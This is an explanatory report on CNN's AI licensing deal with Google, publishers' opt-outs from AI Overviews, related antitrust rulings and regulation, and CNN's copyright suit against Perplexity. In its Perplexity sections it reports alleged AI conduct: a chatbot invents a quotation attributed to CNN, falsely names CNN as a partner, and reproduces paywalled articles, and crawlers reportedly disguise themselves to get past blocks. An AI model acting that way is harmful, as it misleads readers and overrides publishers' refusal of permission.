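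The British competition regulator ordered Google to supply click figures by 3 December 2026. *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company had nothing to announce a month before the deadline. Two days after the deadline, there was still no public confirmation that Google had complied. Google also hasn't confirmed whether publishers outside Britain will get the figures. Dicker pointed out that the data would arrive around Black Friday, when a site that earns money from shopping guides is least willing to experiment with its Google listing.

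Click figures would still leave part of the question open, because the AI Overview about the bridge remains when CNN opts out. Google writes it from other sites' reports, which, according to its help page, "may appear similar to yours". In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people clicked more when the extension removed the whole Overview, which no single publisher can do. CNN could learn more by excluding one section of its site for two months, keeping a similar section in, and comparing the change in search visits to each.

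Search Engine Journal warned that a publisher leaving Google's AI features might also disappear from "Top stories", the row of news links in Search, on some results pages. NewzDash, a company that sells tracking data to publishers, found that Google was placing this row inside AI Overviews on some American results pages for trending news. It also found that the ordinary row didn't appear on those pages, so an excluded publisher might be missing from "Top stories" there entirely. But NewzDash didn't publish its sample sizes, and Search Engine Journal noted that Google hasn't confirmed the effect.

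The opt-out also covers all its features together, so a publisher that likes the links in AI Mode but objects to AI Overviews has to accept both or give up both. Eilidh Wilson of Britain's Professional Publishers Association still sees this all-or-nothing choice as a problem, according to Abu-Fadel. Discover is included too, so publishers that get many readers from it have particular reason to hesitate to opt out.

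### The argument about pressure

Publishers mainly complain that they have little power to bargain with Google. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, partly by paying Apple and other device makers to make it the default search engine, as Fortune (2025) recounts. Search still brings CNN tens of millions of visits a month, most of which it could not get elsewhere.

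Suppose CNN's reporting is worth $30 million a year to Google as material for AI answers. If CNN could withhold it at no cost, Google would have to make an offer, and the two companies might settle on any fee up to $30 million. But if withholding it meant leaving Search, and leaving would cost CNN $100 million, CNN would not withhold it, and Google would get the material for nothing. Both sides would know this in any other negotiation, so any fee would reflect only what Google couldn't already take. A publisher could therefore have bargained under pressure even if it signed willingly and was glad of the money.

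The European Publishers Council, which represents large media companies, made a version of this case to the European Commission in February 2026. The council accuses Google of abusing its dominance by turning a service that refers readers to websites into an "answer engine" that replaces publishers' journalism (European Publishers Council, 2026). The complaint relies on Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which bans such abuse. Rival AI companies also have a grievance, because OpenAI and Amazon pay for news that Google can obtain through its search crawler. Google's dominance in search may therefore give it cheaper material for AI.

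The new opt-out weakens the argument, because CNN can now refuse AI Overviews and keep its ordinary links. In Agarwal and Sen's data, more than half of searches produced no Overview, so a publisher loses much less by leaving the AI features than by leaving Search. The difference will shrink if Google answers more searches with AI. According to reports in July, Google had also threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot deals if they opted out of AI Overviews. If the reports are right, a publisher that refuses to supply AI answers for free also gives up the chance of being paid for other features.

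### Google's reply

Google argues that it doesn't have to run its search engine on publishers' terms. It called its conduct towards Penske a lawful "refusal to deal" on the terms Penske preferred, according to Law360's *PENSKE MEDIA CORPORATION et al v. GOOGLE LLC et al*. American law generally lets a company, even a dominant one, choose whom it does business with and on what conditions. Google also argued that publishers can block indexing entirely and that it doesn't guarantee any traffic to the sites it lists, PYMNTS reported.

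Google also argues that its AI features help websites. Google spokesperson José Castañeda told Columbia Journalism Review that people find Search more helpful with AI Overviews and use it more, "creating new opportunities for content to be discovered". In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, published in June 2026, Google reported that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than a billion. It had also added more links inside the answers and previews of the linked sites. On this view, a publisher that opts out gives up access to a huge audience.

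Google's point about blocking is true, but it doesn't resolve publishers' objection that blocking would ruin them. Its claim about discovery conflicts with the experimental evidence that Overviews reduce clicks. Google's strongest point is that it now offers an opt-out that doesn't affect ranking, though it was slow to do so. In February 2026 Sulina Connal, who leads its news partnerships in Europe, called a separate opt-out a "huge engineering project" (Tobitt, 2026, *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers*). Less than four months later, Google began testing one.

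### Why the court dismissed Penske's and Chegg's lawsuits

Penske and Chegg each sued Google in 2025, arguing that it used its power in search to force them to supply content for AI Overviews and other AI uses without payment. Penske owns Rolling Stone, Variety, Billboard and The Hollywood Reporter. Chegg is an education technology company whose business also depends on people finding its website.

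Their central theory was reciprocal dealing, in which a company provides a service only if the customer gives it something in return. Penske Media's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that publishers have to hand over material for AI in exchange for search traffic from Google. The companies also alleged tying, in which a seller won't supply one product unless the customer accepts another, and said Google had tried to monopolise a further market.

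Mehta, who had ruled against Google in 2024, dismissed both lawsuits on 30 September 2026, writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). Reciprocal dealing requires an agreement, and the companies had described only an "expectation" that Google would send them visitors if they made their pages available. "But an expectation is not an agreement," Mehta wrote. The judge added that this is "simply how a general search engine works" (Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*).

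The other claims failed for different reasons, summarised in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026). A tying claim requires two separate products, and the companies hadn't adequately shown that there were two. Their attempted monopolisation claim defined the market too vaguely, and a court can't judge how close a company is to dominating a market without knowing what the market includes. Mehta did not consider the state-law claims.

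The 2024 ruling didn't help the publishers because American law forbids only certain ways of getting or keeping a monopoly, and that case concerned Google's payments to device makers, not its treatment of websites. Mehta had already dismissed a similar lawsuit in March 2026 from the owners of local news sites in Arkansas and Mississippi. According to Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026), he found that those publishers lacked standing (the right to bring the claim) and hadn't plausibly alleged that Google had monopoly power in online news.

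Neither decision shows that AI Overviews are harmless. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they describe a breach of the law. Mehta wrote that he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers whose work Google repurposes without paying, but he thought that antitrust law couldn't substitute for legislation. The ruling also did not address copyright.

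Penske and Chegg could appeal, but no appeal seems to have been reported by early December. The usual deadline is 30 days from a final judgment, so they may have appealed without anyone noticing or let the deadline pass.

The court's reasoning could lead to a different result for a publisher with a signed contract. If Google does require pilot partners to stay in AI Overviews, that condition would be part of an agreement, not just an expectation. The publisher would still have to prove the rest of its case, including harm to competition. Nobody has shown that CNN's contract contains such a term.

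CNN announced its deal 15 days after the ruling. No source connects the two, and the companies had probably begun negotiating the multi-year contract before the ruling. The dismissal removed one possible source of pressure on Google, but it came too late to explain why CNN wanted a deal.

### Britain's rules

Britain has gone furthest in giving publishers control. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can set rules for companies it has designated as having "strategic market status", and it has designated Google for general search. On 3 June 2026 it imposed its first such rules, set out in *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026). Google announced the test of its opt-out the same day.

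Google must let publishers withhold their content from training and grounding, inside Search and in services such as the Gemini assistant. It may not rank them lower for doing so. It must also attribute their work accurately and explain how to report missing or mistaken credits. The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) sets a 3 December deadline for most of this and allows three more months for page-level controls.

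The CMA defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so the rules appear to protect CNN's articles when Google uses them in AI features in Britain. Google has chosen to offer the opt-out worldwide, but the CMA can't stop it from changing or withdrawing the setting outside Britain, including for American readers.

The rules don't require Google to pay anyone. The CMA expects the rules to put publishers "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals". If refusing does publishers less harm, Google may have to offer them more. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* is more sceptical, because publishers have to opt out themselves and lack the data to judge the consequences. Both views can be right, because a right to refuse improves a publisher's position only if Google believes the publisher might use it.

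### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission could go further than the CMA and punish past conduct. It opened an investigation on 9 December 2025, the day before Google launched the News AI pilot. The Commission is examining whether Google imposed unfair terms on publishers and put rival AI developers at a disadvantage, its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said in a statement quoted by DW. Its concerns also cover videos uploaded to YouTube, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025).

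In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about the opt-out, with answers due by 28 August. PYMNTS's *EU Examines Google’s AI Search Opt-Out for Publishers* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the Commission asked whether they expected to use the setting and what would influence that decision. If most publishers replied that they couldn't afford to use it, the Commission would have reason to treat the opt-out as inadequate. The Commission also asked about Google's closer integration of AI Overviews and AI Mode, which could affect whether ordinary search results remain a real alternative.

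French publishers have also challenged Google over AI Overviews, which launched in France on 22 July 2026. By mid-August, a French press association had asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for them (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). In October, five French publishers' groups submitted evidence from the launch to the European Commission. A fine could reach 10 per cent of Google's worldwide annual revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The Commission does not appear to have reached a decision by early December.

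### What the CNN deal leaves untouched

If CNN licensed its work only for new features, the agreement doesn't affect AI Overviews. Google can still read CNN's public pages with Googlebot and use them in AI answers without paying, unless CNN has opted out. Google would then pay CNN for previewing the bridge story in Google News, but not for using the same story to answer a commuter's question in Search. As Katz puts it, being paid for journalism doesn't necessarily bring more control over how readers find it.

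In principle, CNN could take the fee and still opt out of AI Overviews, since the two arrangements cover different features. It has not announced doing so, and its contract may forbid it. Outsiders could look for signs of an opt-out by searching for recent CNN stories and checking whether AI Overviews link to the site. If the links stopped appearing across hundreds of searches, CNN would probably have opted out.

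### Acting together

A publisher that opts out alone gains little. Suppose ten outlets report the bridge closure, and an AI Overview keeps 400 readers from clicking on any of them but sends five readers to each. If CNN leaves, Google writes the Overview from the other nine, the 400 readers still don't click, and CNN loses its five. If all ten leave, Google may have too little material for an Overview, and many of the 400 might visit a news site again. So each outlet does better by staying in, whatever the others do, even though all ten might do better by leaving together. Even if they all left, Google could still write an Overview from the state's announcement of the closure.

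This gives publishers a reason to organise. The New York Times, The Economist and the French news agency AFP joined SPUR, a coalition that works on standards for the use of journalism in AI, in October 2026. Its founder, David Buttle, thinks Google is trying to send publishers just enough traffic that they stay in its AI products voluntarily and don't demand another form of payment. Common standards could make it easier to state what an AI company may do with an article and to detect breaches. But they don't oblige members to opt out, and The Economist's publisher had not tested Google's controls by November. Competing publishers that agreed on a boycott or a common price could also break antitrust law.

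The News/Media Alliance, a trade association for American publishers, challenged changes to Meta's commercial terms on 16 October, the day after CNN's announcement. Meta pays CNN and several other publishers for news, so this dispute, like the one with Google, involves a company that negotiates with some publishers and sets standard terms for many more.

### Publishers without a paid deal

Most publishers have no AI contract with Google. They can use the same opt-out as CNN, but if they stay in, they usually receive only links in return. The exception is a separate test in which Google pays about 100 digital publishers for contributing to AI answers. Because Google includes every site by default, a small newspaper has to find out that the setting exists, understand which uses it covers and decide with little data. Unlike a large network, it may have no staff to assign to this.

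A local paper is also easier for Google to do without. Suppose its reporter was the first to learn about the cracked girder, and the paper opted out that morning. Once CNN or a television station repeated the facts, Google could write its answer from their stories and link to them instead.

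## What does CNN accuse Perplexity of, and how has Perplexity answered?

CNN sued the AI search company Perplexity on 28 May 2026 in federal court in the Southern District of New York (case 1:26-cv-04427). CNN's *Complaint* (2026) contains five claims, three about copyright and two about trademarks. CNN alleges that Perplexity copied more than 17,000 of its stories, videos, images and other works without permission, and that it attached CNN's name to false statements. Perplexity denies the copyright and trademark claims and has asked the judge to dismiss four of the five.

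### How the answer engine works

Perplexity launched in 2022. Its main product, which it calls an "answer engine", responds to users' questions with written answers and links to its sources. The company's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said it received 780 million queries in May 2025, and investors later valued it at $20 billion.

Perplexity's engine retrieves pages from an index the company built from "hundreds of billions of webpages", or fetches them from the web when a user asks a question, and a language model writes the answer from them. Srinivas has described the company's rule as "you're not supposed to say anything that you don't retrieve". An engine that follows this rule can't answer a question about this morning's news until somebody has reported it.

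Some of the models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Perplexity also has its own, Sonar, which it adapted from a model that Meta released openly. CNN's allegations cover every form in which Perplexity sells the technology, including paid chatbot plans, a web browser called Comet with a built-in assistant, and APIs for software developers.

### Copying CNN's work into the index

CNN alleges that Perplexity first infringes when it gathers CNN's work, before any reader sees an answer. According to CNN, a crawler named PerplexityBot collects its pages for Perplexity's index, and another, Perplexity-User, fetches pages when somebody asks a question. CNN also alleges that Perplexity gets CNN's work from outside companies that crawl the web.

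CNN argues that each of these copies violates its exclusive right to reproduce its work. Under that theory, CNN would have a claim if PerplexityBot stored the bridge story, even if nobody ever asked about the bridge.

CNN alleges the figure of 17,000 works "upon information and belief", which means it believes the figure but can't yet prove it. CNN also reports owning registered copyrights in just over 17,000 works, so the figure seems to come from its list of registered works rather than a count of copies found in Perplexity's index. Given the size of that index, Perplexity may well have copied most of the works, but only its own records could show how many.

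### Copying CNN's work into answers

The second alleged stage is the answer Perplexity's products give users, which CNN claims often reproduces its articles word for word or summarises them so closely that readers have little reason to visit CNN. The complaint contains seven examples, which CNN says it generated in May 2026.

In one example, the prompt asked Perplexity's paid chatbot to "deeply analyze" an article from a single reputable source about Marco Rubio dropping one of his job titles. The chatbot reproduced parts of a CNN article on the subject. Another prompt, which didn't mention CNN or the article's title, led it to reproduce parts of a CNN report about an overheating chemical tank in California that had forced 50,000 people from their homes. CNN gives copyright registration numbers for the other six articles but not for the chemical tank report, which it had published less than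 a week before suing.

The most extensive copying came from the Agent API, a product for developers. CNN asked it for a "sentiment analysis" of a CNN article about the Jeffrey Epstein files and told it to try other approaches if it couldn't reach the text. It returned the whole article. The free chatbot refused to provide the same article in full and offered a summary instead. CNN concludes that Perplexity will copy an article for a fee, none of which goes to CNN. But CNN does not show that it gave both products the same prompt, so differences in wording may partly explain the different results.

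In its paywall allegation, CNN alleges that the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser gave a complete copy of an article about Donald Trump to a user who had no CNN subscription, although the page displayed a prompt to subscribe. CNN does not explain how Comet obtained the text. Some news sites send the full article to every browser and then cover it with a subscription notice, so the assistant may have read text that was already on the user's computer. Either way, a reader who can get the article from Comet has less reason to pay CNN for it.

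Seven examples can show that the products can copy articles, but not how often they do so for ordinary users. CNN doesn't estimate how often Perplexity relies on its work. It asks the court to infer "massive amounts" of copying and points out that only Perplexity has the records of what people asked and what they received. The New York Times, which filed a very similar suit in December 2025, cited a study that found Times content in 1.7 per cent of outputs from Perplexity's APIs.

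### A case about retrieval

Many reports describe the lawsuit as a dispute over training. Knowledge Hub Media's *CNN Sues Perplexity AI Over Copyright Theft*, for example, describes Perplexity as scraping CNN's work "to train its products". Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can't Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025) uses the same label for an earlier suit against Perplexity by Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal.

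None of CNN's five counts accuses Perplexity of training a model on CNN's articles. The first count concerns copies that Perplexity makes as "inputs", which CNN defines as material for retrieval-augmented generation. CNN explains how language models learn and notes that Perplexity trained Sonar further, but it doesn't allege that Perplexity used CNN's articles for this. It also quotes Perplexity's statement that its crawlers are "not used to crawl content for AI foundation models", and objects only that the crawlers collect material for answers.

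CNN's suit is easy to mistake for one about AI training, because it accuses Perplexity of copying CNN's work to "power" its products, and most of the best-known AI copyright suits are about training. The difference affects what CNN could win. If the court ordered Perplexity to stop using CNN's work, Perplexity could delete the stories from its index and block them from its answers without building a new model.

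### False statements and Comet Plus

The trademark counts concern CNN's name, and some of the allegations involve Comet Plus, a Perplexity subscription that gives users access to publishers' articles. When a user asked what Comet Plus was, the chatbot described "a premium news bundle similar in spirit to Apple News Plus" and listed CNN among its launch partners. At the time of the lawsuit, CNN had no such arrangement with Perplexity. CNN argues that the answer falsely implied an affiliation and could lead people to pay Perplexity for CNN articles they wouldn't get.

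CNN also objects to false or incomplete material that appears beside its name. In its example, Perplexity's chatbot was asked for quotations from Mikel Arteta, the manager of the football club Arsenal, and attributed the sentence "I burn every of blood this football to make it better" to CNN's coverage. When asked why the quotations looked wrong, the chatbot gave bad transcription, machine translation or copy-editing as possible reasons.

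CNN claims that such answers confuse readers about who is responsible for them. It also claims dilution, which is harm to a famous trademark's distinctiveness or reputation. For dilution, CNN has to show that such harm is likely but not that readers were confused, so it could win on that claim even if everyone understood that a machine had made up the quotation.

### Blocked crawlers and failed talks

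CNN says it had blocked PerplexityBot from its sites before it began negotiating with Perplexity. The two companies then agreed to a term sheet, an outline of a future contract, effective 1 October 2025. Perplexity would have paid to show CNN's paywalled articles to Comet Plus subscribers. The companies gave themselves sixty days to finish the contract, but Perplexity began promoting CNN's participation the day after the term sheet took effect.

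The two companies never finished the agreement. CNN says they disagreed on several points, including limits on how Perplexity could use CNN's work in answers, and ended the term sheet on 24 November. Perplexity later removed CNN's name from its announcement of Comet Plus, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens' *How CNN's Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against Perplexity AI Could Alter the Fair Use Landscape*. CNN blocked PerplexityBot again after the talks. On 10 December it sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop using its content and trademarks, and it says Perplexity never replied.

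CNN alleges that the blocks didn't work. Perplexity states in its own documentation that Perplexity-User "generally ignores robots.txt rules". CNN also cites an August 2025 investigation in which the internet company Cloudflare found that Perplexity used undeclared crawlers, disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, after websites had blocked its declared ones. CNN calls the investigators independent, but Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers. CNN has not published a test of its own sites and alleges only that Perplexity probably used similar methods on them.

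Ignoring robots.txt may not break the law by itself. In December 2025, a judge in the same court ruled in digital publisher Ziff Davis's suit against OpenAI that ignoring robots.txt did not violate the federal ban on bypassing technical protections for copyrighted works. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, calls this the first such decision in an AI copyright case. CNN makes no claim under that ban. The blocks and the letter serve mainly as evidence that Perplexity knew it lacked permission.

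### What CNN wants

CNN wants a jury trial, a permanent order against the alleged conduct, and an unspecified amount of money. It asks for actual damages, Perplexity's profits, legal costs, triple damages on the trademark counts, and statutory damages, which are sums fixed by law that an owner can claim without proving a loss.

US law sets statutory damages for copyright infringement at $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 17,000 works, the total would be between about $12.8 million and $2.6 billion. This range assumes that CNN proves infringement of every work and that each one qualifies for a separate award. The law treats a compilation as a single work, so Perplexity could argue that articles CNN published or registered together count only once.

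Citing press reports, CNN also alleges that Perplexity saved money in 2024 by paying CNN nothing, while spending $48 million on cloud computing and $8 million on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### "You can't copyright facts"

Perplexity responded publicly with one sentence from its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer: "You can't copyright facts." Bloomberg Law quoted it in its report on the filing, *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI*.

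The statement is correct, but it doesn't excuse an answer that copies a reporter's paragraphs. PPC Land (2026) reports that Michael Goodyear of New York Law School thinks even short news articles usually qualify for copyright. He sees the key question as whether the thousands of alleged cases involve whole paragraphs or only paraphrases and facts. CNN's case is stronger for its seven examples, since all of them include verbatim text. Its claims over summaries are harder to judge because it gives no detailed example of an infringing summary.

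### The August motion

On 21 August 2026 Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the second to fifth counts. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Complaint* (2026) leaves the first count, on copying into the index, for later, so the case would continue even if the court granted the motion in full.

Perplexity mainly argues that the user makes any copy that appears in an answer. Direct infringement requires what courts call volitional conduct, meaning that the defendant itself caused the copying. Perplexity relies on a 2008 decision about Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record programmes on its computers and play them back at home. The appeals court for New York held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording. Perplexity compares a prompt to that button because none of its employees does anything after the user types.

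The comparison fits some of CNN's examples better than others. Three of the prompts to the Search API, another product for developers, used all or part of an article's title, much as a Cablevision customer picked a programme. But when the user asked about the chemical tank, Perplexity's software selected the CNN article and the sentences to repeat. Perplexity correctly replies that Cablevision also selected the channels from which its customers could record, and that the court still held the customers responsible. However, Cablevision's customers knew which film they were recording, whereas a commuter who asks whether the bridge is open hasn't asked for three of CNN's paragraphs.

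Perplexity also argues that CNN has given no facts about more than 99.9 per cent of the works on its list. CNN describes answers that copy seven articles, and if the judge agrees with Perplexity, CNN could pursue the output claims only for those seven. Perplexity contends that CNN's lawyers engineered the prompts to get those answers.

This cut might save Perplexity less than it seems to, because an owner receives one statutory award per work, no matter how many times the defendant copied it. CNN could still seek an award for all 17,000 works under the first count. The cut would matter much more if the court later excused the copies in the index as fair use but not the copies in the answers.

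**Responsibility for users.** CNN anticipated the argument that users make the copies. Its third count claims that even then, Perplexity is liable for helping them or for profiting from what they do. Against the claim that it helped, Perplexity cites *Cox v. Sony*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision in a case music companies brought against an internet provider over its customers' piracy. Under that ruling, a company is liable for helping only if it intended people to use its service to infringe, which means it either encouraged them to or tailored the service to infringement.

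CNN's evidence that Perplexity encouraged infringement includes an old company slogan, "Skip the links". Perplexity says the slogan was a lawful offer to save people from reading many pages. That seems a fair reading, since someone can skip the links and still receive only facts. On profiting from infringement, Perplexity argues that its prices depend on how much people use its products rather than on whether the answers contain copied text. CNN's best reply is that the paid product reproduced the Epstein article and the free one refused to. The motion doesn't address that difference.

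If Perplexity won on both points, its users, not Perplexity, would be responsible for any copying in its answers. CNN would then have little practical remedy for that copying, because it is unlikely to sue millions of users.

**CNN's name.** Perplexity argues that the chatbot's description of Comet Plus was accurate because CNN had been a launch partner. But the chatbot told users they "get" the bundle, which sounds like a current offer. Perplexity defends its ordinary citations as nominative fair use, which lets a company use a trademark to refer to the trademark's owner. It would be hard to cite a CNN article without naming CNN.

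Perplexity calls the Arteta quotations an isolated technical malfunction and points out that the chatbot warned that they looked garbled. CNN says the warning came only after the user asked what was wrong, so someone who didn't ask might not have seen it. Perplexity makes a stronger point when it objects that one example is weak evidence of damage to a worldwide reputation.

### Where the case stands

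The motion, covered in Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*, seems to be the latest reported event. CNN would normally have had to respond within weeks, but neither a response nor a ruling had appeared in public coverage by early December 2026.

CNN will probably argue what The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune argued in May, in suits that CNN has told the court are related to its own. According to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025), the newspapers told the judge that Perplexity can't blame users for the outputs of a system it built. Judge Loretta Preska has both the Times case and CNN's, so a decision in one would strongly suggest the result in the other. Perplexity's arguments against the newspapers were nearly the same as its arguments against CNN, including the complaint that the newspapers had offered no facts about 3,234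 of their 3,240 works.

Perplexity had already made the argument about users against Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025). No judge appears to have ruled on it in any of these cases.

The Dow Jones suit is further along. In August 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla of the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025) or move it to California. CNN cites the decision as a complete defeat for Perplexity, which is accurate but could mislead. The motion concerned where the case should be heard and whether ten added works belonged in it, so the decision does little to settle who makes the copies in an answer.

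A later order in that suit may be more useful to publishers. Moreno (2026), in *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity AI Logs*, reports that Perplexity must hand over seven more months of user activity records. Such records could show whether ordinary users receive copied articles or whether, as Perplexity maintains, only lawyers' prompts produce them. CNN would need to obtain similar records in its own case.

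Two decisions against other AI companies help CNN. In November 2025, a New York federal court let publishers' lawsuit against Cohere, whose system also retrieves news articles, proceed. As Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) explains, the court accepted that summaries that substitute for articles could infringe copyright, and it declined to dismiss the trademark claims. It also let the claims over users' infringement proceed, but that ruling predates *Cox* and may carry less weight now.

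In the Ziff Davis case, *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025) allowed several claims against OpenAI to continue. One claim, which resembles CNN's complaint about the Arteta quotations, was that AI answers diluted a publisher's trademark by carrying its name but none of its work. Neither decision binds Preska, and both judges had to assume that the publishers' allegations were true.

### Perplexity and the Google deal

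CNN's complaint and its October agreement with Google show what it objects to and what it is willing to sell.

| | Perplexity, as CNN alleges | Google, under the October deal |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | None. CNN blocked the crawler and sent a letter. | A multi-year contract |
| Payment | Nothing | A fee that neither company has disclosed |
| Product | Answers to any question, sometimes with whole articles | Experimental AI features, which in the pilot include article previews and audio briefings |
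| Control | Blocks that Perplexity got around | Contract terms that are not public |

CNN was willing to license its work for AI answers, and it agreed to an outline deal with Perplexity that covered even its paywalled articles. The talks failed partly over what the answers could contain, so CNN seems to have cared about control as well as price.

In the complaint, CNN also says it normally sets "explicit guardrails" on how licensees use its work and makes them collect articles through channels it specifies instead of scraping its sites. If the Google contract follows that practice, it probably includes a data feed and some limits on what Google may show. But CNN was describing its licences in general, nearly five months before it announced the Google deal, and it had a reason to stress its strictness in a lawsuit about unlicensed use.

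The contrast is weaker outside the deal, because AI Overviews in Google Search are more like Perplexity's answers than like a preview of one CNN article, though Google does let publishers opt out of them. CNN told the court that it lets search engines crawl its site on the understanding that they will send readers to CNN and not use its work to keep those readers "within their own search ecosystem". Publishers make much the same complaint about AI Overviews, but CNN has not announced a suit against Google over them.

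## Does a paid licence with Google help CNN in court?

The Google deal could help CNN if Perplexity argues that its copying was fair use. Perplexity's August motion mainly concerns other questions, so a ruling on fair use would probably come later in the case. The deal matters most to the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market.

CNN can try to prove two kinds of market harm. The first is lost readers, because a commuter who learns about a cracked girder from Perplexity may never open CNN's story. CNN doesn't need a contract with Google to argue that. The second is lost licence fees, and the contract is evidence of that harm. Courts also ask what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, so CNN can point to the fees it would lose if every AI company copied its work without paying.

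### The licensing argument

Set out in steps, CNN's argument would run like this:

1. The fourth factor covers harm to the market for licensing a work, as well as lost sales of the work itself.
2. AI companies pay to use current journalism in their products, as Google has agreed to pay CNN.
3. Perplexity uses CNN's journalism in the same kind of way and pays nothing.
4. If AI companies could do this freely, fewer of them would buy licences, or they would pay less.
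5. Perplexity's copying therefore harms a market for CNN's work, and the fourth factor weighs against fair use.

The second step is the easiest to prove, since Meta, Amazon and OpenAI also pay for news. The third step depends on how similar Google's features are to Perplexity's answers.

CNN has little direct evidence for the fourth step. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), *Time* magazine had agreed to pay $25,000 to print excerpts from Gerald Ford's memoirs. *The Nation* obtained the manuscript and published key passages first, so *Time* cancelled and did not pay the remaining $12,500. CNN has not publicly named a buyer that abandoned a deal because of Perplexity. Google signed its contract after the alleged copying, so Perplexity could argue that the market survived. CNN could answer that Google would have paid more if nobody were taking the same work without paying, but it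 would need evidence from the negotiations.

### The circularity objection

A copier owes a fee only if the use is not fair. A court that counts the unpaid fee as harm therefore seems to assume that the copier should have paid, which is what it has to decide. Suppose a media critic quotes two sentences of CNN's bridge story to show that the reporter misunderstood the inspectors. CNN could offer critics a $50 licence and then claim to have lost $50. Every fair use avoids a fee that the owner might have wanted to charge, so if a lost fee were enough to make a use unfair, no use would be fair.

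The best-known reply comes from *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the judge in CNN's case. A scientist at the oil company Texaco had photocopied eight articles from a chemistry journal for his files. Publishers already sold licences for such copying through the Copyright Clearance Center. The court counted the lost fees as harm, but considered only losses in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". It also held that unlicensed copying is less fair when there is a ready way to pay for it, though this alone doesn't decide whether the copying is fair use. One judge dissented, partly because he still found the reasoning circular.

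The reply only partly works. It excludes the critic's $50 licence, because owners don't traditionally sell permission to criticise them, and it stops a lost fee from deciding a case alone. But it doesn't fully explain what makes a new market "reasonable". AI licensing was barely a business before 2023, and publishers could have created it by threatening to sue over fair uses, since a company may buy a licence to avoid the cost of a lawsuit even if it expects to win.

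The Second Circuit added a further limit in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), holding that owners can't claim lost fees for transformative uses, meaning those that give the work a new purpose or character. A publisher had printed small images of concert posters in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead, and the court found that the book used them as historical evidence rather than as posters.

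That makes the argument less circular, because a court can look at the purpose of the copying before it counts any fees. Google's payments to CNN help show what the copying cost CNN if Perplexity's answers serve much the same purpose as a news article, but they matter little if the answers serve a new one. The licence can therefore strengthen CNN's case, but CNN must first build that case on other evidence.

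*Fox News Network v. TVEyes* (2018), another Second Circuit decision, is closer to CNN's situation. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and charged businesses to search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court found the service somewhat transformative but ruled against it, reasoning that customers' willingness to pay showed there was a market for the clips and that TVEyes had kept Fox from earning money in it. Perplexity also charges for some products that deliver other companies' news. But TVEyes always showed Fox's own footage, while Perplexity's answers may contain only facts, which CNN has no right to charge for.

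Perplexity's best precedent is probably *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which the Second Circuit allowed Google to scan millions of whole books for a search tool that displayed short snippets. Perplexity could argue that its index is a similar tool. But the decision depended heavily on the snippets being too short and scattered to replace a book. In CNN's example involving the Epstein files, a Perplexity product returned an entire article.

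### Two California rulings

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI companies on training. Both refused to count lost licence fees for it.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training language models on books was highly transformative and a fair use. He treated Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books as a separate use and did not excuse it. The authors who sued argued that Anthropic had harmed a developing market for training licences. Alsup accepted that such a market might develop but held that copyright law did not entitle them to it. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. That amount doesn't show what a licence is worth, because the settlement resolved past claims over pirated copies and gave Anthropic no permission for future use.

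Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* and relied on the circularity objection. Since training was transformative, the thirteen authors could not count the fees Meta might have paid for it as market harm. But Chhabria thought another kind of harm, known as market dilution, might often defeat fair use. Under this theory, a model trained on novels can produce endless competing novels and reduce human authors' sales. The thirteen authors lost largely because they offered no meaningful evidence of market dilution.

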